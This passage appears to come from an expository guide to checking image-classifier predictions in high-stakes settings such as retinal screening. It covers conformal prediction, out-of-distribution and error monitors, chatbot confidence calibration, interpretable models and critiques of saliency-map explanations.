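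In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) also use the whole list of scores. For each class, they average the scores of the correct answers. They pass a case to a person if its scores are at least as far from that average as those of the nearest known error. This rule is cautious, but one error with scores close to the average is enough to send most of the cases in that class to a person.

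A classifier's scores can also reveal hardware faults. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) trained a small second network to detect from a classifier's raw output when radiation had corrupted one of the classifier's stored weights. The second network was more than 90% accurate for single faults. Its training examples did not include images that the intact classifier got wrong, so it does not check for ordinary errors.

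### Sets of classes with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the idea in 1998, and a version from 2002 needs no retraining for new cases. Take a classifier that assigns each retinal photograph to one of the five grades of retinopathy, from 0 to 4. With an error level of 10%, the procedure is:

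1. Collect 999 photographs with known grades that played no part in training.
2. Run the classifier on each one and calculate 1 minus the score of the true grade. The result is large when the network gave the true grade a low score.
3. Sort the 999 results and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. The position is $(999 + 1) \times (1 - 0.10)$.
4. For a new photograph, return every grade for which 1 minus its score is no larger than the threshold.

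If the 900th smallest result is 0.85, the set includes every grade with a score of at least 0.15. A photograph with scores of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 gets the set {0, 1}, and a photograph with a score of 0.93 for grade 0 gets {0}.

The guarantee is that the set $C(X)$ for a new photograph $X$ contains the true grade $Y$ with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error level:

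$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

If we knew the new photograph's true grade, we could calculate 1 minus that grade's score and rank the result with the 999 earlier ones. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order (ignoring ties). The set misses the true grade only if that place is after the 900th, which has a probability of 100 in 1,000. This proof does not require calibrated scores or even a good classifier, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

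The error level has to suit the classifier. The nurse's two-class classifier is already right 92% of the time, so at an error level of 10% the threshold would be below 0.5, no set would contain both classes, and some sets would be empty. At a level of 2%, doubtful photographs would get both classes, which amounts to abstention.

Suppose the sets for 300 of 1,000 photographs contain both classes and the other 700 contain one. At the chosen error level of 2%, about 20 of the 1,000 sets miss the true class. All of these are among the 700, because a set that contains both classes cannot be wrong, so the single verdicts are wrong about 2.9% of the time. The 2% guarantee covers all the sets together, but the nurse sends people home based on the single verdicts.

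The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If the sets contain the true grade for 92% of a group of 900 patients and for 72% of another group of 100, the overall figure is 90%. A maker can extend the guarantee to each group by calibrating separately for each one. This requires knowing in advance which groups matter and having enough labelled photographs from each.

The guarantee no longer applies under distribution shift. If a new camera leads the network to give the true grade lower scores, more than 10% of the results will exceed the old threshold. If 25% do, the sets will contain the true grade only 75% of the time. The sets may not grow as a warning, because a network can give high scores to unfamiliar images, as Hein and colleagues showed. To detect the drop, the clinic would need an expert to grade a sample of the new photographs, which it could then use to recalibrate.

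### Disagreement between networks

A maker can also train several networks on the same photographs, each from different random starting weights, and compare their scores. The networks will mostly agree on typical eyes but are more likely to disagree on unusual ones, because the training photographs put fewer constraints on the rules the networks learn for those eyes.

Suppose five networks give a photograph of an eye "disease" scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, which average 0.72, and all five give a second photograph 0.72. A check based on the average treats the two photographs alike. The wide spread of scores for the first suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an eye, and more examples might help. The agreement on the second suggests that the image itself is ambiguous, perhaps because it is blurred.

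Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. Geifman and El-Yaniv considered this impractical for deep networks in 2017 and tested a less demanding substitute called Monte Carlo dropout. It runs one network on the same photograph many times, switching off a random selection of units near the output each time, and measures how much the score of the leading class varies. On small photographs it worked about as well as the top score. On a larger collection with 1,000 classes, when the network answered 60% of the cases, the error rate was 10% with the top score and more than 20% with dropout.

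Networks can agree and still be wrong. Those trained on the same photographs are affected by the same gaps and labelling mistakes, and if the photographs don't include a rare condition, all five networks may classify it as healthy. A hospital also can't add this check on its own, since someone must train more networks or have access to the internal workings of the existing one.

### Chatbots as classifiers

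General-purpose chatbots can also classify photographs, as when a forager uploads a picture of a mushroom and asks whether it is edible. Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of classes, a chatbot can reply that the photograph does not show enough to tell. When it gives a verdict, there are three common ways to obtain a confidence score.

One check is to read a chatbot's token probabilities. A chatbot produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If "edible" has a score of 0.60 and "poisonous" has 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, the confidence in "edible" relative to "poisonous" is $0.60/0.75$, or 80%. This check requires an interface that displays the probabilities, which ordinary chat windows do not. The result can also mislead, because "toxic" and "deadly" mean much the same as "poisonous"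 here but have their own scores, which the calculation leaves out.

The forager can also ask the chatbot how sure it is. The chatbot generates any percentage it gives in the same way as the rest of its reply, so the figure is not guaranteed to match how often such replies are right.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The result depends on the chatbot's temperature, the same $T$ as in temperature scaling. If the probabilities of "edible" and "poisonous" are 0.8 and 0.2 at $T = 1$, about eight of ten replies will say "edible". At $T = 0.5$ the share rises to 94%, and near $T = 0$ all ten will agree, even though the chatbot has no more information about the mushroom.

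Mattei and Loureiro distinguish calibration of the next token from calibration of the answer to a question. They cite 2025 research by Nakkiran and colleagues, which found that language models are fairly well calibrated in both senses after their initial training on text. Calibration gets worse with later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and with step-by-step reasoning before the answer, both of which are common in chatbots. Reasoning probably has this effect partly because, once the chatbot has written "so this is a chanterelle", the token "edible" becomes almost certain, even if the identification was wrong.

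Researchers have used temperature scaling to repair some of this damage, fitting $T$ to labelled questions as they would to labelled photographs. A forager has no set of labelled questions. The provider could assemble one, but a temperature fitted to examination questions may not work for mushrooms, and the provider would have to fit $T$ again for each new version of the model.

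## Checks that look at the input and inside the network

A softmax score is the last step of a long calculation. A check can also use what comes before it: the conditions in which someone took the photograph, the photograph itself, and the numbers that the network's inner layers produce. Safety engineers and machine learning researchers developed such checks separately. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Guiochet and colleagues sort them by the question that each one answers:

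- Is the system within its operational design domain, the written list of conditions under which it should work?
- Does the input resemble the training data?
- Does this particular model show signs of failing on the input?

The answers can differ for the same photograph. Suppose the maker of the nurse's classifier specifies adults with diabetes and one model of camera. A photograph of a 15-year-old falls outside the written conditions, even if the retina looks like those in the training set and the classification is correct. A photograph of an adult, taken with the right camera but through a clouded lens, may meet every written condition and still look unlike the training photographs. A clear photograph of a typical eye can pass both checks even though the network misses a faint lesion. That photograph is an out-of-model-scope input, meaning one that this model gets wrong, whether or not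 it resembles the training data.

### Rules for the operating conditions

Dario and colleagues' example is a system that finds the runway in a camera image while an aircraft is landing. Its written conditions require the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and rolled by no more than 10 degrees to either side. Satellite positioning and motion sensors can supply these numbers. Before the network runs, the check compares each number with its limits and rejects the image if any number is outside them.

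Engineers can verify this check like ordinary software because it has a complete specification, whereas the runway detector has none to test against. For example, they can confirm that the check accepts a descent path of 3.8 degrees and rejects one of 3.81.

The rules can check only conditions that someone has measured. The written conditions for landing also require clear daylight without fog or rain, but the team left weather out of its check because the image collection had no data on it. When the team added fog, blur and noise to the images but left the recorded positions unchanged, the position check could not detect any of the damage.

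A clinic could check the camera model in the image file and the patient's age in the medical record. Image quality, which IDx-DR also checks, is harder to turn into a rule. A program can measure sharpness exactly, but someone has to decide from examples how sharp a photograph must be for a reliable result.

### Simple measurements of the image

To find images unlike the training data, Dario and colleagues measure each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. They fit a curve to the training images' values for each property and set cut-offs at its extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The check flags a new image if any of its four values falls outside the cut-offs.

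If each property's range left out 1% of ordinary photographs, and the four properties were independent, the check would flag $1 - 0.99^4$, or 3.9%, of them. That is 39 of the nurse's 1,000 photographs on a normal day. If the flags were unrelated to the network's errors, the network would have misclassified only about three of the 39. The check would be much more useful if the camera's flash were failing and every photograph came out dark.

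These measurements can't detect unfamiliar content. An image of a retina with a rare tumour may have normal brightness and colour. One remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for irrelevant images. Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network grades how far a joint at the base of the skull has closed, in five stages, and they trained a sixth class on X-rays taken for other purposes. In one test the network put all 176 jaw X-rays in the sixth class, but its training data had included jaw X-rays, so the result doesn't show that it would reject an unfamiliar kind of image, such as an X-ray of a hand.

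### Distance to the training examples

Another way to compare content is to use the network's features, the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for an image. Researchers usually take the layer just before the output. In a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, that layer produces 512 numbers, so each photograph becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. Photographs that the network treats alike are close together in this space, even if their pixels differ.

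The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the centre of a class, relative to how much the class spreads in that direction. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* describes the usual method, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training features of each class.

 That 2022 paper gives each class $k$ its own mean $\mu_k$ but uses one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread, for all classes. The distance of a new photograph with features $z$ from class $k$ is

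$$d_k(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu_k)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k)},$$

and the check flags the photograph if even the smallest of these distances is above a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) notes that the original version repeated the calculation for every layer.

Suppose there are only two features. The mean is (0, 0) for healthy eyes and (6, 0) for diseased eyes, and both classes have a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. Photographs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the healthy mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances from it are $2/2 = 1$ and $2/0.5 = 4$. Both photographs are further from the diseased mean. With a threshold of 3, the check flags only the photograph at (0, 2), because eyes in the training set rarely differ that much from their class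 mean in the second feature.

In the same example, distances and softmax scores can complement each other. A photograph at (20, 0) is 7 units from the diseased mean, so the check flags it, although the network would probably give "disease" a score near 1. A photograph at (3, 0), halfway between the classes, is only 1.5 units from each mean and passes, but its softmax scores would be close to 0.5.

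The method assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption on real features and found that it did not hold. Their check needs no such assumption. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new photograph to its $k$-th nearest training photograph:

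$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

The check flags the photograph if $r_k$ is above a threshold. The maker typically sets this threshold so that 95% of ordinary photographs pass, and needs no unfamiliar images to do so.

Suppose that healthy eyes photographed with two cameras form two clusters, at (−4, −1), (−4, 0), (−4, 1) and at (4, −1), (4, 0), (4, 1). Their mean is (0, 0), where there are no photographs. A new photograph at (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 from the healthy class, so it appears typical. But its nearest-neighbour distance, with $k = 3$ and without the scaling, is 4.1, compared with 1.5 for a photograph at (4, 0.5), inside one of the clusters.

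Sun and colleagues compared the checks on a network trained on ten kinds of object, using five collections of unfamiliar images. With thresholds set to pass 95% of ordinary images, the top softmax score wrongly passed 58% of the unfamiliar ones on average, Mahalanobis distance 38% and nearest neighbours 29%. The results varied widely between collections. Mahalanobis distance passed only 9% of photographs of house numbers but 84% of photographs of places, more than the 62% that the softmax score passed.

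*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the method works very well on inputs very different from the training data but often fails on similar ones. The proposed fix is to take the input's distance from each class and subtract its distance from the training set as a whole, so that features shared by all classes count for less. The similar inputs matter most in a clinic, because a nurse would notice a photograph of a thumb without help but would not notice that a retina has a disease missing from the training set.

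### Why no detector recognises everything unfamiliar

These checks work on some collections and fail on others for a mathematical reason. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no algorithm trained only on ordinary inputs can learn to detect unfamiliar ones in general. For any such algorithm, there are some combinations of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs on which its error won't approach the lowest achievable level, however large the training set grows.

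The main obstacle is the overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar photographs. Suppose that 10% of ordinary photographs and 50% of unfamiliar ones are so hazy that nobody can tell the two groups apart, and that a detector handles all the others correctly. If a share $\alpha$ of all photographs is unfamiliar, accepting the hazy ones gives an error rate of $0.5\alpha$, and rejecting them gives $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Accepting them is better only when $\alpha$ is below one sixth. But the algorithm cannot learn $\alpha$ from the training set, which contains no unfamiliar photographs. Whichever rule it learns will therefore be wrong for some clinics, however many training photographs it has.

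Even when unfamiliar inputs do not overlap with ordinary ones, detecting them can be unlearnable if there are infinitely many possible inputs. The unfamiliar inputs could then lie in any gap between the ordinary ones, and a network of fixed size cannot fit every such arrangement.

Fang and colleagues also identify assumptions that make detection learnable. One is that ordinary and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but so large that this result offers little practical help. If the developer has to deal with only a limited number of ordinary distributions, as is normal in practice, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can come close to the best possible result on both the ordinary inputs and every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration. The theory also supports detection when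 unfamiliar images clearly differ from ordinary ones in content and style.

The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for detectors that only have to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations. A maker can therefore reasonably promise that a check will detect photographs from a named list of wrong cameras, but not every unusual input.

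### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested how well 20 checks separate a network's right answers from its wrong ones on distorted or unusual photographs. For one transformer, the top softmax score ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 85% of the time. Nearest neighbours did so 49% of the time and Mahalanobis distance 42%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Results depended heavily on the network. For a ConvNeXt model, Mahalanobis distance reached 81%, but the softmax score was still higher.

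Most researchers describe distances between features as a test for unfamiliar inputs, but Dario and colleagues count them among the signs of failure because the features depend on both the image and the network. An unusual value may mean that the image is odd or that the network has processed an ordinary one incorrectly. They recommend judging any check that uses the network's internal numbers by how many wrong answers it catches.

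### SelfChecker

SelfChecker, Xiao and colleagues' tool for catching wrong answers, builds on earlier research by Kaya and colleagues, who had found that a network sometimes reaches the right class in an inner layer and then changes it to a wrong one by the final layer. The maker prepares the check once, after training the network:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the output of every layer, leaving out units that hardly vary.
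2. For each layer and each class, estimate how densely the training images of that class fill each part of the layer's output space.
3. Run a separate set of labelled images and, for each class, try every combination of layers. Keep the combination that best distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The density estimate in step 2 places a small bell curve on each training example and averages the curves. Suppose a layer produces a single number, which is 1, 2 and 3 for three healthy eyes and 5, 6 and 7 for three diseased ones. With bell curves of standard deviation 1, a new eye with a value of 4.5 has a density of 0.05 under "healthy" and 0.17 under "diseased", so this layer's output suggests disease.

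When the network classifies a new image, SelfChecker finds the densest class in each of the layers selected for that answer. If this class differs from the answer in at least half of the layers, SelfChecker prepares an alarm. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 1. The densest classes in its three layers were 1, 6 and 6, so two of the three differed from the answer.

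Before raising the alarm, SelfChecker uses another set of layers to work out an alternative answer. If this matches the network's answer, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. The same step can also raise an alarm that the first vote missed. The whole process takes about 35 milliseconds per image.

Across ten combinations of network and image collection, SelfChecker raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of right ones. At those rates, it would flag 48 of the 80 errors made by the nurse's classifier and 19 of the 920 correct answers. But the average includes two networks that chose among 100 classes and were wrong about a third of the time, and SelfChecker caught more than 80% of their errors. On a ten-class network with 92.2% accuracy, close to that of the nurse's classifier, it caught 49% of the errors and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the right answers. At these rates, it would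 catch 39 errors in the clinic and raise 11 false alarms.

Xiao and colleagues also adapted the method to networks that steer cars. For one of them, SelfChecker caught 201 of 203 anomalies, but its published scores imply that about two thirds of its alarms were false. Anomalies were so rare that false alarms on 9.4% of normal inputs outnumbered the true alarms.

### Boxes and on/off patterns

A simpler check records the range of values that each unit in a layer takes on the training images. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes this check and a variant that records only whether each unit is on or off.

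With two units, the recorded ranges form a rectangle, so researchers call the method a box monitor. Suppose the first unit stayed between 0.2 and 0.9 for healthy eyes in the training data, and the second between 0 and 0.4. If the network classifies a new eye as healthy but the units' values are 0.5 and 0.7, the point is outside the box and triggers a warning. The comparison is very fast, and *Outside the Box* (2019) found it effective at detecting new classes in standard image collections.

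A box can also enclose large areas with no training examples, like the gap between the two camera clusters. Developers therefore often group the examples and draw a smaller box around each group. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) measures how tightly such boxes fit, and also draws boxes around the examples that the network got wrong.

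The on/off variant stores every pattern that occurred in training and warns about any new one. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), a network for traffic signs misclassified about 3.3% of images, but the check flagged 32.9% of all images. Even if it caught every error, at least nine in ten of its warnings were false. Forty units can form about a trillion different patterns, so even a large training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. Developers can reduce the false alarms by accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in a few units, but the check will miss more errors.

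### Conditions calculated from the weights

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a tool that uses a technique from program verification. DeepInfer starts with a condition on the output, such as a score of at least 0.95, and works backwards through the layers to find the conditions the input must meet to produce that output.

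For a network with a single unit that doubles its input $x$ and outputs $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, the score is at least 0.95 when $x$ is at least 1.47. With many units per layer, the calculation usually has no exact solution, so DeepInfer uses an approximation. It then counts how often a new case breaks the resulting conditions and compares the counts with those for earlier cases. If more input values have counts above the usual level than below it, DeepInfer marks the prediction as wrong.

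The conditions describe inputs that should lead to a high score, but a prediction with a high score can be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues therefore had to test whether broken conditions coincide with errors. They used 29 small networks that make predictions from tables, such as eight measurements per patient for diabetes. They report a recall of 0.98, but they seem to count correct predictions as the positives. If so, DeepInfer accepted 98% of the correct predictions, and the figure does not measure how many errors it caught. They did not test DeepInfer on images, where a condition on a single pixel would mean little.

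### Two monitors from 2026

Shin and Kim's own check, CANARY, uses a distance alongside the softmax score. They argue that most distances between features measure how well the classes separate, which the softmax score already reflects. CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the input image to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the softmax score into percentiles among correctly classified images and combines them, giving the softmax score 70% to 95% of the weight.

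CANARY did at least as well as the softmax score in 382 of 385 tests with five networks, and was only negligibly worse in the other three. But the gains were small. For the transformer, CANARY ranked right answers above wrong ones 85.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the softmax score. For the weakest of three networks, the figures were 84.1% and 83.2%. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error if the image is typical of the wrong class, so it would not flag a diseased eye whose features match those of healthy eyes.

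*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) treats the outputs of successive layers as a signal, like a sound recording, and analyses their frequencies and other statistics. A small additional network learns from examples of right and wrong answers to predict failures. It ranked them correctly 79% of the time on average, but the three training runs behind that average scored 50.0% (no better than chance), 90.9% and 96.2%. The method also performed near chance with a smaller classifier.

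Arunan reports only 50.5% for the top softmax score, but Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 93% on the same collection of photographs with a different network, so the apparent advantage over softmax may come largely from an unusually weak baseline.

### What a buyer can add

Most of these checks need access that a hospital does not have. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) is an exception because it treats the classifier as a black box. It makes many slightly altered copies of an image, classifies each one, and flags the original answer if too few copies get the same class. Katz and colleagues designed the method for adversarial images, whose wrong class tends to disappear when the pixels change slightly. Ordinary errors may be more stable, since a network that misses a faint lesion will probably miss it in the copies too.

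| Check | What it needs | Who can add it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for operating conditions | The written conditions, plus sensors or records | Buyer or maker |
| Simple image measurements | Images, ideally the training images | Buyer or maker |
| Extra class for irrelevant images | Retraining the network | Maker |
| Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours | Features and training images | Maker |
| SelfChecker | Outputs of all layers, labelled training and validation images | Maker |
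| Box and on/off monitors | Outputs of at least one layer, training images | Maker |
| DeepInfer | Weights and a set of earlier cases | Maker, or a buyer who has the weights |
| CANARY | Features, scores, labelled training and validation images | Maker |
| Spectral monitor | Outputs of several layers, labelled examples of errors | Maker, or a buyer who has the weights |
| Altered copies (DEM) | Unlimited use of the classifier, images for calibration | Buyer or maker |

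A hospital without the training images could set cut-offs for brightness and colour from its own photographs. The check would then detect later changes in the clinic, such as a failing flash, but would miss any differences that had existed from the start between the clinic's photographs and the training images.

A maker can supply some of these checks without sharing any patient's photograph. For a network with 512 features and two classes, a Mahalanobis check needs 1,024 averages and about 131,000 numbers for the covariance matrix. A nearest-neighbour check has to store the features of individual training images, which for CANARY take up about 0.6 gigabytes on a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Retraining the network changes its features, so the maker then has to rebuild any check based on them.

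## The view that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models

A monitor leaves the black box in place and warns about some of its mistakes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would replace the black box with an interpretable model wherever an error can harm people's health or take away their liberty. An interpretable model is one whose form the maker has restricted so that people can follow it or so that it obeys known facts about the field. The meaning of "interpretable" therefore differs from field to field.

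An interpretable model for tables of data can be very simple. One example predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, the proprietary software that courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, 73% of the forms ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) will contain at least one mistake.

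### Why not explain the black box instead?

An explanation for a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong some of the time, and the user cannot tell when. If an explanation model matched the nurse's classifier 90% of the time, it would classify about 100 of the 1,000 eyes differently.

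A model may match another model's predictions but calculate them differently. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so the journalists' model could match its scores without describing how COMPAS works.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, though many developers accept black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the real gains came from reading the results and correcting the data. There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and the larger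 this set of models, the more likely it includes one that people can follow. This argument makes such a model plausible for a given task but does not prove that one exists or show how to find it.

Rudin would therefore put the burden of proof on the maker. One possible rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make companies report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. Without such rules, companies can profit from secrecy while other people are harmed by the errors. Rudin concedes that the stricter rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies out of useful fields.

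The stricter rule also depends on what "equally well" means. If a black box classified 920 of 1,000 eyes correctly and an interpretable model 910, the maker could claim the black box was better, although chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The weaker rule avoids this problem by letting the buyer see both figures.

### Classifying by comparison with examples

The evidence that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes is strongest for tables, where each column already has a meaning. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, so an interpretable image model needs a different design. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and tested it on 200 species of birds.

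Ordinary network layers first turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of features. For every species the network has ten prototypes, each of which is the feature list of one patch in a real training photograph. The network finds the cell closest to each prototype and converts the squared distance $d^2$ between them into a similarity score:

$$\log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon},$$

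where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. A squared distance of 0.01 gives a score of about 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. A weighted sum of these scores gives each species its total, and softmax turns the totals into the final scores.

In one test photograph, a bird's head scored 6.5 for similarity to the head of a red-bellied woodpecker from the training set, and its wing scored 4.4 for similarity to a woodpecker's wing. If both scores have a weight of 1, they add 10.9 to the total for that species, which the model chose. The user sees boxes around the head and wing, next to the training photographs they resemble. The model used these comparisons to calculate its answer, so they are not an explanation added afterward.

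Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks. Its accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the ordinary version of the same network to 3.5 below it. Combining three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but gave readers up to 30 prototypes per species to look through. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that researchers have extended the method to mammograms.

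A deep network still computes the features that determine which patches count as similar. A user can see that the network matched two patches, but isn't shown why. With birds the reason is often obvious anyway, because the patches show two similar heads. If a network matched a patch of diseased retina to a healthy prototype, a nurse would see two orange patches and have no way to judge the match.

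### Concepts between the image and the verdict

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of findings that people have named and then calculates its prediction from those findings alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

Suppose a retinal model estimates haemorrhages ($h$), fatty deposits ($f$) and new blood vessels ($v$), each on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates a raw score for disease, $-2 + 3h + 2f + 4v$, and converts it into a probability. For one photograph it estimates 0.9, 0.1 and 0, which gives a raw score of 0.9 and a 71% probability of disease. Almost all of the evidence is the supposed haemorrhage. An ophthalmologist who recognises the red spot as dirt on the lens can set $h$ to 0, which lowers the probability to 14%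 and changes the classification to "healthy".

On the knee X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller average error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3). On the bird photographs, the bottleneck models misclassified between 19.9% and 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Correcting two findings per X-ray cut the error to about 0.3, but Koh and colleagues took the corrections from the labels, which is equivalent to having a user who is always right.

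The researchers also tested whether the networks relied on misleading backgrounds. During training, each bird species appeared against its own kind of scenery, and in the test they shuffled the scenery. The standard network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Learning about wings and beaks made the bottleneck models less dependent on the scenery.

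The maker has to pay people to label the findings, and the model's estimate of a finding may not measure what it is named for. When Koh and colleagues trained one model mainly to get the final grade right, its estimates drifted away from the named findings, and replacing them with the true values made the grades slightly worse. The estimates can also be inaccurate. In *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a system that grades arthritis through readable findings, agreement with human labels on bone spurs averaged 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor who trusted the displayed reasons would often be misinformed about the bone spurs, even when the grade was right.

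### Heat maps and local approximations

Most medical products that offer explanations add them to a finished black box. The most common kind for images is a heat map (or saliency map), which colours the regions that influenced the classification. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a popular way to make one. The network's last convolutional layer produces many small grids, each recording where some pattern occurs. The method weights each grid by how strongly it affects the raw score of the chosen class, then adds up the weighted grids. If two grids have weights of 2 and −1, a region with values of 3 and 1 gets a heat of 5. A region with values of 1 and 4 gets −2, which the method sets to zero. It then enlarges the heat map to the size of the photograph.

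Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the class.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum $g$ that predicts these scores from which patches are visible, and highlight the patches with the largest weights.

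The fit minimises $\sum \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$, where $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for copy $z$, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. If greying out a patch with a red spot lowers the disease score by about 0.6 regardless of what else is visible, that patch gets a weight of about 0.6. The result describes the classifier's behaviour only on images close to this photograph. In 2016, explaining one classification by a large image network took about ten minutes.

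Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people without machine learning expertise could use LIME to improve a classifier that labeled texts as Christian or atheist. The classifier correctly classified 94% of test posts from the newsgroups it was trained on, but only 57% of pages from religious and atheist websites. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. Crowd workers each looked at ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers then retrained it. After three rounds, it was much more accurate on the websites. Each sequence of three rounds took about eleven minutes.

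In this experiment, lay users repaired a model by spotting a flaw that affected many of its predictions. They knew enough about religion to see that "Host" was irrelevant, and they did not have to decide whether any single prediction was right. A nurse does have to decide that, and knows much less about what a relevant patch looks like.

### Tests of heat maps

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made new heat maps after each step. A method that explains the network should produce very different maps once the weights are random. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps as before. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple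 program that outlines objects without any training.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them and did no better than chance on new images. Some methods still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Plain Grad-CAM and maps based on simple gradients passed both tests. A map that passes depends on the network and the labels, but it may still be too imprecise to be useful.

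The heat maps were often too imprecise for chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 comparison of seven methods on ten conditions that found the maps located signs of disease less well than radiologists did. The Decoder reported that one suspected cause was low resolution. The original maps were only 14 by 14 pixels and were enlarged to fit X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square about 140 pixels across, which could contain much more than a small lesion.

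Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that even an accurate map can give false reassurance about a single patient. The map marks a region, but the clinician has to guess which feature in it influenced the network, and will tend to assume it was the sign a doctor would use. If the map is bright over a haemorrhage, the network may have responded to the haemorrhage, a nearby vessel or a reflection from the flash. Rudin makes a similar point with a photograph of a husky, whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same.

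Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation instead. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against such criticisms. The two sides may be thinking of different uses. Heat maps can help developers find a flaw that affects many cases, as LIME did with the newsgroup posts, even if they are not reliable enough to confirm a single diagnosis.

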